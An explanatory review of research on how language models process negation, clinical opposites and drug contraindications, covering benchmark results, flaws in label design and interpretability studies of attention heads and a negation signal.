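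Hypo- and hyper- are prefixes, so studies of negative prefixes, as in "unable" and "incorrect", might seem relevant. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) used CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation, and sorted the questions by the kind of negation cue in the passage. The table shows accuracy before any extra training on negation.

| Model | Prefix or suffix ("unable") | Single word ("not") | Several words ("no longer") |
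|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 47.0% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.3% | 57.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% | 60.5% | 67.5% |

Prefixes and suffixes were the hardest type of negation for every model except BERT. Tan and Blanco then trained each model to predict, from one sentence, whether the next would contain a negation. Training on prefixes and suffixes raised RoBERTa's overall accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0%, compared with 65.2% after training on single words. They credit the improvement to learning about negation. However, RoBERTa also reached 63.9% after training on affirmative sentences alone, so most of its gain may have had another cause. That control training lowered the other three models' scores, which fits their explanation better.

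The benefit also extended beyond prefixes and suffixes. RoBERTa improved by 13 to 15 points on all three types of cue. The largest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained only 0.7 points overall and 0.2 on prefixes and suffixes.

The probability benchmark from July 2026 seems to show the reverse. Across 29 models, Hasan and colleagues found 52.3% accuracy on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% on matching questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Twenty-five of the models did better with the prefix. Much of that gap is probably because "Is it not correct that...?" can read as a request for agreement. "Not" wasn't always harder, since models scored 56.5% on "Is it not probable that...?", about the same as the 56.0% on "Is it incorrect that...?"

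The two studies may not conflict. Hasan and colleagues used two common words in a fixed position, while Tan and Blanco's training set had 167 cues with prefixes or suffixes, many as rare as "uncarved". Models might handle familiar prefixed words easily but struggle with unusual ones. Petcu and colleagues also found that models did worse on prefixes and suffixes than on "not" in NevIR. This support is only partly independent, because NevIR's items come from CondaQA.

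None of this transfers neatly to potassium disorders, because "unable" negates "able", while hypokalemia and hyperkalemia are contraries, meaning a patient can't have both at once but can have neither. A model that learned to treat hypo- as a negation would misclassify every patient with normal potassium.

### Tests of swapped clinical opposites

We found no systematic test of how often current models confuse high values with low ones, left with right, or agonists (drugs that activate a receptor) with antagonists (drugs that block it). We can't estimate this from the embedding results, for the reasons above. A few studies with other aims come close to measuring it.

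Besides negation, Balogh tested sentence pairs that differed in severity, anatomical direction or drug name, and pairs from real chest X-ray reports that differed only in "left" or "right". Balogh describes the left-right task as saturated, which suggests that the models' internal features separated the two sides about as well as the test could measure. The models were small, and the study didn't ask them clinical questions.

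*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested how well models find errors in medical text. The models rarely missed a single swapped term in a short, self-contained statement, but more often missed errors that depended on information spread over several sentences, such as a series of lab results. If the same pattern holds for opposites, a model would probably detect the error in "hyperkalemia" next to a potassium of 2.9, but might miss it if the value appeared much earlier in the note. The study gives no counts for these observations and doesn't separate opposites from other swaps.

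*RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (Ghinea, Corbeanu and Dumitran, 2025) examined 75 questions from Romanian biology exams that every model tested had answered wrongly. One question was what hyperglycemia, or high blood sugar, can cause. The models alternated between "hyposecretion of insulin" and "hypersecretion of glucagon", while the answer key gave "hyposecretion of glucocorticoids". Ghinea and colleagues suspect that the models picked hormones that often appear alongside glucose in their training data, but they didn't test this.

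The models probably didn't confuse the prefixes in this question. Too little insulin and too much glucagon both raise blood sugar, so the models seem to have named causes when the question asked for an effect. The authors also warn that their answer keys may contain errors. They chose this question because every model had failed it, so it can't show how common such mistakes are.

Another of their examples is closer to a polarity error. Most models agreed that gravity helps blood return to the heart from veins below it, when gravity helps blood return from veins above the heart.

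The team ran into a related problem while preparing the questions, when they used Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemma 2 9B to fix the grammar of text extracted from PDF files. The models were told to preserve the meaning but often changed it, particularly by correcting answer options that were meant to be wrong. In a clinical note, the same kind of error could replace an unusual but accurate finding with a more common one.

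## Contraindications: knowing the rule and failing to apply it

A contraindication can reverse a treatment decision even when the note contains no negative word and no pair of opposites. Consider a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Her eGFR is 25, and she takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Judging this prescription takes three steps:

1. Metformin treats type 2 diabetes, so the default is to give it.
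2. Her eGFR is 25.
3. An eGFR below 30 rules metformin out, which overrides the default.

The patient's kidney function cancels a conclusion that the other facts supported. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, because a new premise can overturn a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction. A model can therefore reach the wrong answer from correct facts if it checks the prescription one pair at a time and stops too soon.

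| Pair checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Metformin and type 2 diabetes | Standard treatment |
| Metformin and 1,000 mg twice a day | Ordinary dose |
| Metformin and an eGFR of 25 | Ruled out |

A model that checks only the disease and the dose will endorse the prescription. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) used this patient as an example and attributed such errors to models splitting a three-way relation between drug, dose and condition into pairs. But metformin is ruled out for her at any dose, so the model would only need to check one more pair and let that result override the others. A true three-way case would be a drug that is safe at full dose for patients with healthy kidneys but only at half dose for patients with weak ones.

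### High scores on the rule, low scores on the case

Jullien's team wrote ten items for each of four kinds of reasoning. In each item, a model reads a premise and a statement and labels the pair "entailment" if the statement follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two can't both be true, or "neutral" if the premise doesn't establish whether the statement is true or false.

| Family | Example | Correct label in the template | Mean accuracy | Knowledge probes |
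|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 8 of 20 wounds healed with a silver cream, with no comparison group. Statement: the cream speeds healing | Always contradiction | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Compositional grounding | The metformin patient. Statement: the treatment should help her blood sugar, heart and kidneys | Always contradiction | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Epistemic verification | A urine culture is positive, but the doctor suspects a pulled muscle. Statement: she has a urinary infection | Contradiction or entailment | 0.24 | 0.93 |
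| Risk state abstraction | Injection-site pain was common and heart attacks were rare. Statement: the pain was the highest risk | Contradiction or entailment | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The six models were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. Each answered every item ten times with a direct prompt and ten times with a chain-of-thought prompt. The models also judged two statements as true or false for each item. For the metformin patient, one statement was that the dose was contraindicated because severe kidney impairment greatly raises the risk of lactic acidosis. The other was that the dose was acceptable.

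Jullien and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.918 on these knowledge probes and 0.25 on the reasoning items, with 0.04 on compositional grounding. (The means in the table come from the scores they list for each model, which average about 0.21 overall rather than the reported 0.25.) A model's repeated answers to the same item agreed 87% of the time, so the errors weren't random. The team concludes that models have the clinical knowledge but lack the internal structure to apply it, and that making them larger won't be enough to fix this.

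Chain-of-thought prompting raised mean accuracy only from 0.196 to 0.226. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, 0.078, almost entirely because its causal attribution score rose from 0.22 to 0.64. GPT-4o and Gemini didn't change, and o3 did slightly worse. On compositional grounding, the mean rose from about 0.04 to 0.05. Three of the six models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) are built to reason before answering, so even their "direct" answers probably involved some reasoning.

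### What the answer key rewards

The label balance makes these scores hard to interpret. In causal attribution and compositional grounding, a model that labeled every statement a contradiction would score 1.00 without using the premise, and one that accepted every statement would score zero. The other two families mix contradiction and entailment, but the paper doesn't report the proportions. "Neutral" is never the correct label in the four templates.

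A model could therefore score near zero on compositional grounding because it tends to accept statements or because it tends to answer "neutral". The difference matters for a patient, since accepting the statement approves a dangerous prescription, while "neutral" only withholds judgment. The paper doesn't count the two kinds of wrong answer separately. The one wrong answer it prints for the metformin patient, the main example, was "neutral" rather than an endorsement.

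"Neutral" is also a defensible answer to that item. The statement predicts that metformin will bring her certain benefits, and a drug can lower blood sugar even when it is too dangerous to give. The American College of Physicians, or ACP (2021), summarizes research that found safety concerns and no evidence of benefit at an eGFR of 30 or below, but that doesn't show the drug has no benefit. The wound item has the same problem, because without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the cream speeds healing. The paper describes a "neutral" answer to it as correct, although the template would count that answer as wrong.

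The instructions differed too. For the knowledge probes, the team told models to use "established medical knowledge". For the reasoning items, they asked only how the statement related to the premise, and they didn't define the labels. The premise doesn't mention that metformin is risky for patients with weak kidneys, so "neutral" was a reasonable answer for a model that relied only on the text. The probes also state the reason for the contraindication, so they test whether a model recognizes the rule, while a doctor would need the model to recall it unprompted.

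But a habit of accepting statements can't explain all the results. In epistemic verification, accepting every statement would score 0.5 if half the items gave the right diagnosis, but the models averaged 0.24. Always agreeing with the doctor in the premise would score zero, because the doctor is always wrong. In one printed reply that follows this pattern, the infection was described as seeming reasonable on the evidence, then labeled a contradiction because the doctor disagreed.

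The "neutral" reply to the metformin item is also some evidence for the team's view. The printed part discusses what metformin is usually good for but doesn't mention the patient's eGFR. Every model except Llama scored at least 0.96 on this family's probes, so the model that wrote the reply probably had the rule available and didn't use it. "Knowing without applying" is therefore plausible, but an accuracy of 0.04 on ten items with a single correct label is a poor estimate of how often it happens. Jullien and colleagues call their conclusions "indicative rather than definitive".

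### Picking the safe drug from three

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of the constant label. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,443 simulated consultations, 1,063 involving a contraindication and the rest a drug interaction. After reading the dialogue, a model chooses among a drug unrelated to the patient's symptoms, one that would work but is unsafe for this patient, and one that is effective and safe. The score is the share of cases in which it picks the effective and safe drug, so a model that refuses every option scores zero.

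DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on the contraindication cases, at 59.3%. The average across eight models was 44.2%, and GPT-4 scored 42.9%. Random guessing would score 33%. A model that always ruled out the unrelated drug but ignored the contraindication, choosing at random between the remaining two options, would score about 50%, and seven of the eight models scored below that.

Accuracy didn't rise steadily with model size. Llama 3.1 scored 44.6% with 8 billion parameters, 34.0% with 70 billion and 46.0% with 405 billion. (The article's text gives 43.3% for the largest model. Some of that model's percentages by department also fit fewer questions than other models answered, so Zhao and colleagues may have left out some of its replies.) The average score on drug interactions was only 28.2%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that something in the cases drew models toward a wrong option.

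The article doesn't report which wrong option the models chose. The test was designed to catch models that pick the unsafe drug, whereas picking the unrelated drug suggests that the model didn't know what the drugs were for.

The "safe" answers are uncertain as well. Zhao and colleagues compiled a database from medical websites and counted a drug as safe if it treats the condition and the database doesn't list the relevant risk for it. If the database missed a risk, an unsafe drug would be scored as the correct answer. GPT-4 screened the cases for realism, but the article describes no check by doctors or pharmacists and no human score for comparison. All eight models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

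### Two drugs for the same patient

A model can also err by being too cautious. If it advised against metformin for everyone with kidney disease, it would be right about the woman with an eGFR of 25 but wrong about many others who could benefit from the drug. NIDDK's *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)* cites estimates that the revised US guidance of 2016 allowed a million more people to take metformin, and the research that ACP summarizes linked the drug to lower mortality at an eGFR of 45 or above.

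A test made up only of contraindicated drugs can't detect this. Let h be the share of contraindicated drugs that a model flags, and f the share of permitted drugs that it flags by mistake. If every item is contraindicated, the score is simply h, and a model that flags everything is perfect. With equal numbers of both kinds,

accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.5 + (h − f) / 2.

Flagging more drugs of both kinds raises h and f together and leaves the score unchanged. Only telling them apart helps.

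Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, applied this idea to intensive care records by pairing each contraindicated drug with another drug that the same patient had received. Very sick patients have more contraindications, so a model could otherwise score well by flagging every drug for patients who looked sick. On these pairs, that model would flag both drugs and get one wrong.

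The list of contraindications came from PrimeKG, a public database of relations between drugs, diseases and genes. In one example, an 83-year-old woman is taking the antibiotic vancomycin. The prompt doesn't explicitly mention a kidney problem, but her creatinine is above 4 mg/dL, a sign of severe kidney impairment. PrimeKG lists kidney disease as a contraindication for vancomycin. The model, a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, gave "yes, contraindicated" a probability of 0.03 when given only her test results, 0.002 when given only the list, and 0.65 when given both.

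The table gives the accuracy on 800 items of each kind, where guessing scores 0.5.

| What the prompt contained | Condition evident from lab values | Condition evident from a radiology report |
|---|---|---|
| Basic record | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Basic record and patient findings | 0.516 | 0.519 |
| Basic record and drug's contraindications | 0.560 | 0.546 |
| All of these | 0.636 | 0.751 |

By the formula, an accuracy of 0.636 means that h was only 27 percentage points higher than f. The model flagged contraindicated drugs more often than permitted ones, but it was far from reliable even when given both the test results and the rule.

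Du and colleagues took unusual care to remove shortcuts from their test. In early versions, permitted drugs often had no contraindication list, so a model could identify them from the missing list alone. Contraindicated drugs also had lists about three times as long as those of permitted drugs. The team required a list for every drug and matched the lengths. They then removed permitted drugs whose lists contained near-synonyms of the patient's condition, such as "edema" for "pulmonary edema".

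When an item compares two drugs for the same patient, a model can still guess the answer from which drug is riskier in general. A second set of 70 items, from a study of Alzheimer's disease, prevents this by pairing two patients and asking about the same drug for each. A smaller Qwen3.5 model scored 0.50 with the list alone, 0.57 with the patient findings alone and 0.79 with both.

The labels are weaker than the design. A "permitted" drug is one for which PrimeKG lists no relevant contraindication, and some of the contraindications it lists are wrong. For example, it lists a clotting disorder caused by heparin as a contraindication for the blood thinner fondaparinux, which is a standard treatment for that disorder. Vancomycin is also a doubtful case. Doctors commonly give it at an adjusted dose to patients with poor kidney function, so the model's initial "no" may have been sensible.

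### What retrieval adds

If a model doesn't know a rule, the obvious remedy is to retrieve the rule and add it to the prompt. Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini and official Korean drug-safety lists in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*. Without retrieval, the model answered 49% to 57% of questions correctly. With the matching entry retrieved, it reached 94% on drugs unsuitable for children, 87% on drugs to avoid in pregnancy and 89% on drugs that shouldn't be taken together.

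Those are look-up questions, such as whether a pregnant woman can take a certain brand of tablet, where the one feature that matters is already in the question. Du and colleagues found a similar gain on plain facts, where complete PrimeKG lists raised accuracy on contraindications from 0.537 to 0.958. But when the model had to identify the relevant condition from a patient's lab values, its accuracy was only 0.636, even with both the list and the values.

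This comparison supports the idea that models know a rule but fail to apply it better than Jullien and colleagues' scores do, because the prompt included the rule and the labels were balanced. The comparison isn't exact, since the questions differ and part of the difficulty is recognizing kidney disease from a creatinine value, which also requires knowledge.

The model does use the retrieved rule. In a harder test, it ranked five drugs that one patient had received and put the right one first 57.5% of the time. When the team deleted the single decisive entry from the list, that fell to 29.9%, about the same as with no list.

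Incomplete retrieval can also cause polarity errors. When Du and colleagues cut the lists to 12 entries, the model identified only 48% of the true relations in three families of factual questions, compared with 91% when the lists were complete. It apparently treated relations missing from the list as nonexistent. For side effects, the model scored lower with a shortened list than with no list (0.642 against 0.725). A warning in the prompt that the list might be incomplete helped in one family and made no difference in the others.

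The model also followed wrong entries about as readily as right ones. The team used prescribing records to sort PrimeKG's contraindications into those that doctors seem to respect and those they regularly ignore. Supplying the entry raised the model's score against PrimeKG by similar amounts in both groups.

Neither team retrieved full drug labels. A label could help where a bare list can't, because it gives thresholds. For example, the FDA's metformin rule distinguishes an eGFR of 25 from one of 50, while a list entry that only says "kidney disease" doesn't. The model would still have to find the patient's value and compare it with the threshold.

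### "Should" and "should not"

Drug labels often phrase contraindications as prohibitions, such as "should not be given to patients with severe renal impairment". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested whether models' answers change when a proposal says "should not" instead of "should". They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each followed by a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and asked whether the model agreed.

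The audit counted a model as endorsing an action if it agreed that the action "should" be taken or disagreed that it "should not" be. Four small open models endorsed the actions 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not". With a more complicated negative wording, the figure was 100%. Hasan and colleagues repeat the 77% and 100% as the rates at which open models endorse prohibited actions, but the audit calls these figures upper bounds.

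Converting the figures back into plain agreement shows why.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

A model with a settled view should agree with either the "should" or the "should not" proposal and reject the other, so its agreement rates for the two should add up to 100%. The small models rejected about three quarters of the proposals with either wording, which shows insensitivity to negation but is not the same as recommending robbery. Human readers checked 102 replies that had been counted as endorsements and found that 39 were not. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed the action. By the readers' coding, the endorsement rate across all models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not".

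The medical part of the audit has two dilemmas. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a life-saving drug and must choose between a young father in prison and the doctor's own elderly uncle. In the other, a patient describes plans to assault someone, and the question is whether to break confidentiality. Answers changed less with the wording here than in any of the other six fields. The average swing across all four wordings was 36 percentage points, compared with 65 for financial dilemmas. Elkins and Chun treat that difference as exploratory because each field has only two cases.

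Commercial models were still inconsistent on the medical cases. Their measured endorsement of the proposed action fell from 41% with "should" to 7% with "should not", which means they agreed with the "should not" wording 93% of the time. The two agreement rates add up to 134%, where consistent answers would add up to 100%, so these models leaned toward accepting a proposal regardless of its wording, while the small models leaned toward rejecting it.

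*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, also found medical cases the most stable and described the confidentiality case as almost unaffected by wording. That can't be true of every model, because at least three small ones have the maximum instability score for both medical cases. Reasoning modes made some model families more consistent but not others.

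Neither dilemma involves a contraindication. Elkins and Chun say they didn't test whether models follow a prohibition on a drug label, which is a different task from agreeing with a proposal. A clinical version could pair "She should continue metformin" with "She should not continue metformin" and vary the patient's eGFR. At 25 or 80, a model should accept exactly one of the two. At 38, where the FDA leaves the decision to the doctor, it could reasonably reject both.

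## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"

A model that gives the same answer with and without "not" may have ignored the word or responded to it too weakly to change the answer. The output is the same in both cases, but examining the logits, the raw scores of the candidate words, can show which fault occurred.

| Prompt | Logit of "metformin" | Logit of "amoxicillin" | Metformin's lead |
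|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that treats diabetes is | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| A drug that does not treat diabetes is | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

The word "not" narrows the gap by 3, but metformin still leads, so the model answers wrongly. If these were the only two candidates, metformin's probability would fall from 99% to 88%. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that "not" had no effect.

Two measures distinguish whether a model responds to the negation from whether its answer changes. Let L be the original answer's lead on the positive prompt, and s the amount by which the negation reduces that lead. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which s is above zero. Accuracy on negated prompts is the share in which s is greater than L, so that the other answer comes out ahead. The example counts toward sensitivity but not accuracy, because its shift of 3 is not greater than its lead. If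 the lead had been 2, the same shift would have counted toward both.

### High sensitivity and low accuracy

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities on 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings each. A typical pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with "frog" and "dog" as the candidate answers. The six models have roughly 7 billion parameters each. All are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

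| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated prompts, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

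Llama's sensitivity is 47 points higher than its accuracy on negated prompts, so in at least 47% of the pairs, the negation moved Llama toward the right answer but it still answered wrong.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure, because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. In the printed example, "not" also replaces "indeed", which may favor the original answer, so "not" may account for only part of the shift. Still, the shift isn't random. When the team used two arbitrary words as the candidates instead, none of the models produced an average shift as large in 500 tries.

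Zhou and colleagues think the models' accuracy was near 50% because they were biased toward the original answer, not because they were guessing. They looked for signs of this bias in saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then partly recovered and leveled off, while the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. If the model had been guessing, its accuracy would have stayed near 50% throughout.

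### Attention that restores the usual answer

Each layer of a model runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some heads in the later layers, which they call shortcut heads, promote whatever answer usually goes with the words in the prompt, whether or not the prompt negates them.

To test this, they switched off (ablated) the later attention. From a chosen layer onward, the last token of the prompt could attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker that carries no meaning. This change was smaller than it sounds, because the two tokens already received 64% to 80% of the models' attention on average. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by 8 to 21 points.

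In the invented example, suppose the shortcut heads add 2.5 to metformin's lead on both prompts. Without them, metformin would still correctly lead on the positive prompt, by 2.5, and amoxicillin would lead by 0.5 on the negated one. This matches the team's finding that accuracy on positive prompts stayed close to normal at the cutoff that worked best for negated ones.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team tried every layer as the cutoff and reported the best result on the same prompts. This matters most for the two Qwen models, whose gains were smallest. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads explain at most part of the problem. "Late" is also imprecise, since the harmful attention in Llama centers on layer 17 of 32, and switching off much later layers made little difference.

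### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

A model could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression and construction. In suppression, it would call up animals in general and then push down the amphibians. In construction, it would combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that promotes words such as "mammal".

Researchers traced how Llama 3.1 and Mistral process "not". By Llama's layer 4, a simple classifier could detect from the model's activations at the negated word whether "not" came before it. Attention around layer 14 then carried information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, and disabling that attention sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts.

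To see what this attention carried, the team used the logit lens, which treats a model's intermediate numbers as if they were its final ones and lists the words they would make most likely. The attention promoted "solid" when the prompt contained "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for places not near the ocean. Another language model checked the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers and found at least one related to "not Y" in over 80% of the prompts. It found suppressed words related to Y in just over 30%. The team concludes that models both construct the meaning of "not Y" and suppress Y, but rely more on construction.

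The examples are good evidence that construction happens. The two percentages are weaker evidence that it dominates, because one related word among 90 is an easy threshold to meet and the team didn't run the same check on positive prompts. Suppression may also be harder to detect with the logit lens, since the words at the bottom of its list are often meaningless.

Construction can get the meaning of clinical text wrong even when the model responds to the negation. A model that built "not hyperkalemia" the way it turned "not gas" into "solid" could arrive at hypokalemia, whose embedding is likely to be nearby, even if the patient's potassium was normal.

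Other studies also find that models process negation mainly in the early and middle layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) looked for the internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones. In early layers, the strongest such pattern worked for affirmative sentences but gave reversed results for negated ones. By the middle layers, the strongest pattern worked for both. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, found that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 of that small, old model most influenced its response to negation. Disabling them weakened the response on the team's own sentences but slightly strengthened it on a second dataset, so their role is unclear.

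Negating a concept doesn't erase it from the model. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models instructions such as "do not mention" a certain word, and found that most became more likely to produce the word soon afterward. About 27% of attention heads raised the word's probability, while 30% lowered it. But the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, so the increase may have come from naming the word rather than forbidding it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared forbidden concepts with concepts mentioned normally and concepts never mentioned. Forbidden concepts were easier to recover from the model's internal numbers than unmentioned ones, but harder than those mentioned normally. Some trace of chest pain probably also remains after "denies chest pain", and the model needs that trace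 to represent what the patient denied.

### Repeated answers in newer models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested newer models on a different kind of question in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions from six existing datasets, covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", so any other city was a correct answer. After filtering out ambiguous and ungrammatical items, they had 105,048 pairs.

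They counted only cases in which a model answered the original question correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer to the negated question in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The other six models, all open, ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models repeated the answer less often, with rates of 61% at 4 billion parameters, 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion. When models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

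Some of the repetition may not reflect a failure to process "not", because the questions are so unusual that a model might reasonably treat the word as a mistake. The team had people check the wording of a sample but not answer the questions, so there is no human score for comparison. Sonnet 5's perfect score on logic problems with a clearly defined "not" also suggests that the wording matters.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. The logit example predicts this, because a confident answer has a larger lead to overcome. The team shows this pattern only for the six open models, and it was much clearer in some than in others.

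Models also tended to fall back on a default answer. If a model usually answers negated questions about capitals with "Paris", it will be right for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, models changed their answer less often when it was already the default. Part of this result may be circular, because the team identified the defaults from the same test outputs, so an answer could count as a default simply because the model kept repeating it.

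### A shared signal and a favored substitute

To find out where "not" takes effect, Yoon and colleagues copied the model's internal numbers from one prompt in a pair to the other and measured how much the answer changed. In Gemma 3 12B, the effect of "not" traveled mostly through words such as "the capital of" and then to the end of the prompt, while the direct route from "not" to the end mattered little.

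The word "not" changed the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt in much the same direction regardless of the question. The change for each question had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the mean change. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. Subtracting it restored the original answer in up to 49% of the cases in which Gemma had successfully changed its answer.

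The evidence for the signal was less convincing in other models. In the team's main comparison, subtracting the signal raised the rate of original answers from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B but had no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate stayed at about 20%. Subtracting it at an earlier layer had more effect in Llama, so the choice of layer explains some of the difference.

In Gemma, the signal led to three further changes:

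- Some attention heads took in less information from words such as "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads paid more attention to "the capital of", which kept the answer within the category of cities.
- Certain neurons, the units that process each token's numbers between attention steps, favored particular candidates such as "Paris".

The neurons tended to promote the same candidates whatever the original answer was. So the model seems to weaken "Madrid" and separately promote a stock alternative, rather than work out that the answer is Madrid and then choose something else. This usually gives an acceptable answer.

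The neurons that supposedly promote "Paris" mostly suppressed "Madrid". When the team doubled the change in the 256 most influential neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.3, but that of the substitute also fell, by 1.1.

All three changes also occurred when the model repeated its answer, but they were weaker. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when Gemma changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it didn't. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the correction is often too weak to overturn a confident answer.

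They tested this on 606 repeated answers. Blocking what five heads retrieved from words such as "Spain" left 95% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the change in the neurons left 59% unchanged, and doing both left 58%. The stronger correction fixed about two in five failures, nearly all through the neurons. They found no sign in any of four models that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in the cases that failed. Confident answers are harder to negate, but the source of their extra strength is still unknown.

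### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak, training a model to make it stronger should reduce repetition. Yoon and colleagues designed a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT, to do this. It starts with the logits for the original and negated prompts and exaggerates the difference between them:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits).

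With β = 1, the target is what the model already produces for the negated prompt. ALiT uses the smallest β, up to a limit of 20, that puts another answer ahead by as much as the original answer led before. In the invented example, metformin's lead becomes 5 − 3β and has to reach −5, so β is about 3.3. If metformin had led by only 2, a β of about 1.3 would be enough. Training then moves the model's probabilities for the negated prompt toward the target while penalizing changes to its answers on ordinary questions.

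The team trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, the largest of the factual datasets, and compared ALiT with three existing methods. Standard fine-tuning taught the model to give an answer borrowed from a similar question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one. Unlikelihood training only lowered the probability of the original answer. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and it estimates how often the model gave a usable new answer.

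| Method | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other five datasets | Right kind of answer when changed, other five | Changed and right kind, other five | Variety of answers, other five | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58% | 47% | 97% | 45% | 80% | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 97% | 85% | 98% | 83% | 76% | 77.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 97% | 87% | 99% | 86% | 39% | 77.0 |
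| DPO | 100% | 99% | 53% | 52% | 84% | 77.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 89% | 58% | 52% | 84% | 78.0 |

DPO and unlikelihood training nearly eliminated repetition, but about half of the new answers were the wrong kind of thing, such as something other than a city when the question called for one. Standard fine-tuning gave slightly more usable answers than ALiT, but its answers varied little. On PopQA, the fine-tuned model gave its most common answer for the category 92% of the time.

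A stock answer is wrong when it is also the one to avoid. In those cases, standard fine-tuning lowered the rate of changed answers from 34% to 19%, while ALiT raised it to 40%. In the remaining cases, ALiT reached 67%. ALiT's 40% and 67% are both below its overall rates of 85% and 97%, so this comparison must have selected or weighted the questions differently.

ALiT's success supports part of the diagnosis. The model's own response to "not" points in a useful direction, and strengthening it helps even on datasets not used in training. The results don't show whether matching the correction to the model's confidence helped, because the team didn't compare ALiT with a version that used the same β for every question. The team also included no control items in which "not" should leave the answer unchanged, so ALiT may partly have taught the model to switch its answer whenever a question contains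 a negation.

### How far the two accounts agree

Both teams find that models register "not" but often fail to act on it. They also find that information about the negation passes through other words in the prompt before reaching the end, and that models promote new answers as well as suppress old ones.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to separate attention heads that bring the usual answer back, while Yoon and colleagues attribute it to a correction that is too weak or favors the wrong candidate. In terms of logits, these can be two descriptions of the same shortfall. When metformin leads by 2 on the negated prompt, either removing 2.5 from its support or adding 2.5 to the correction fixes the answer. Showing that one remedy works therefore doesn't rule out the other explanation.

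The teams also disagree about what replaces the original answer. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model works out what "not Y" means, whereas Yoon and colleagues say it picks a familiar member of the category with little regard for what the question excludes.

The prompts probably explain much of this. "Not an amphibian" negates a category that the prompt names, and such categories often have a natural counterpart, as "gas" has "solid". In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model has to recall Madrid to exclude it, and Madrid has no opposite, so a stock alternative is a sensible answer.

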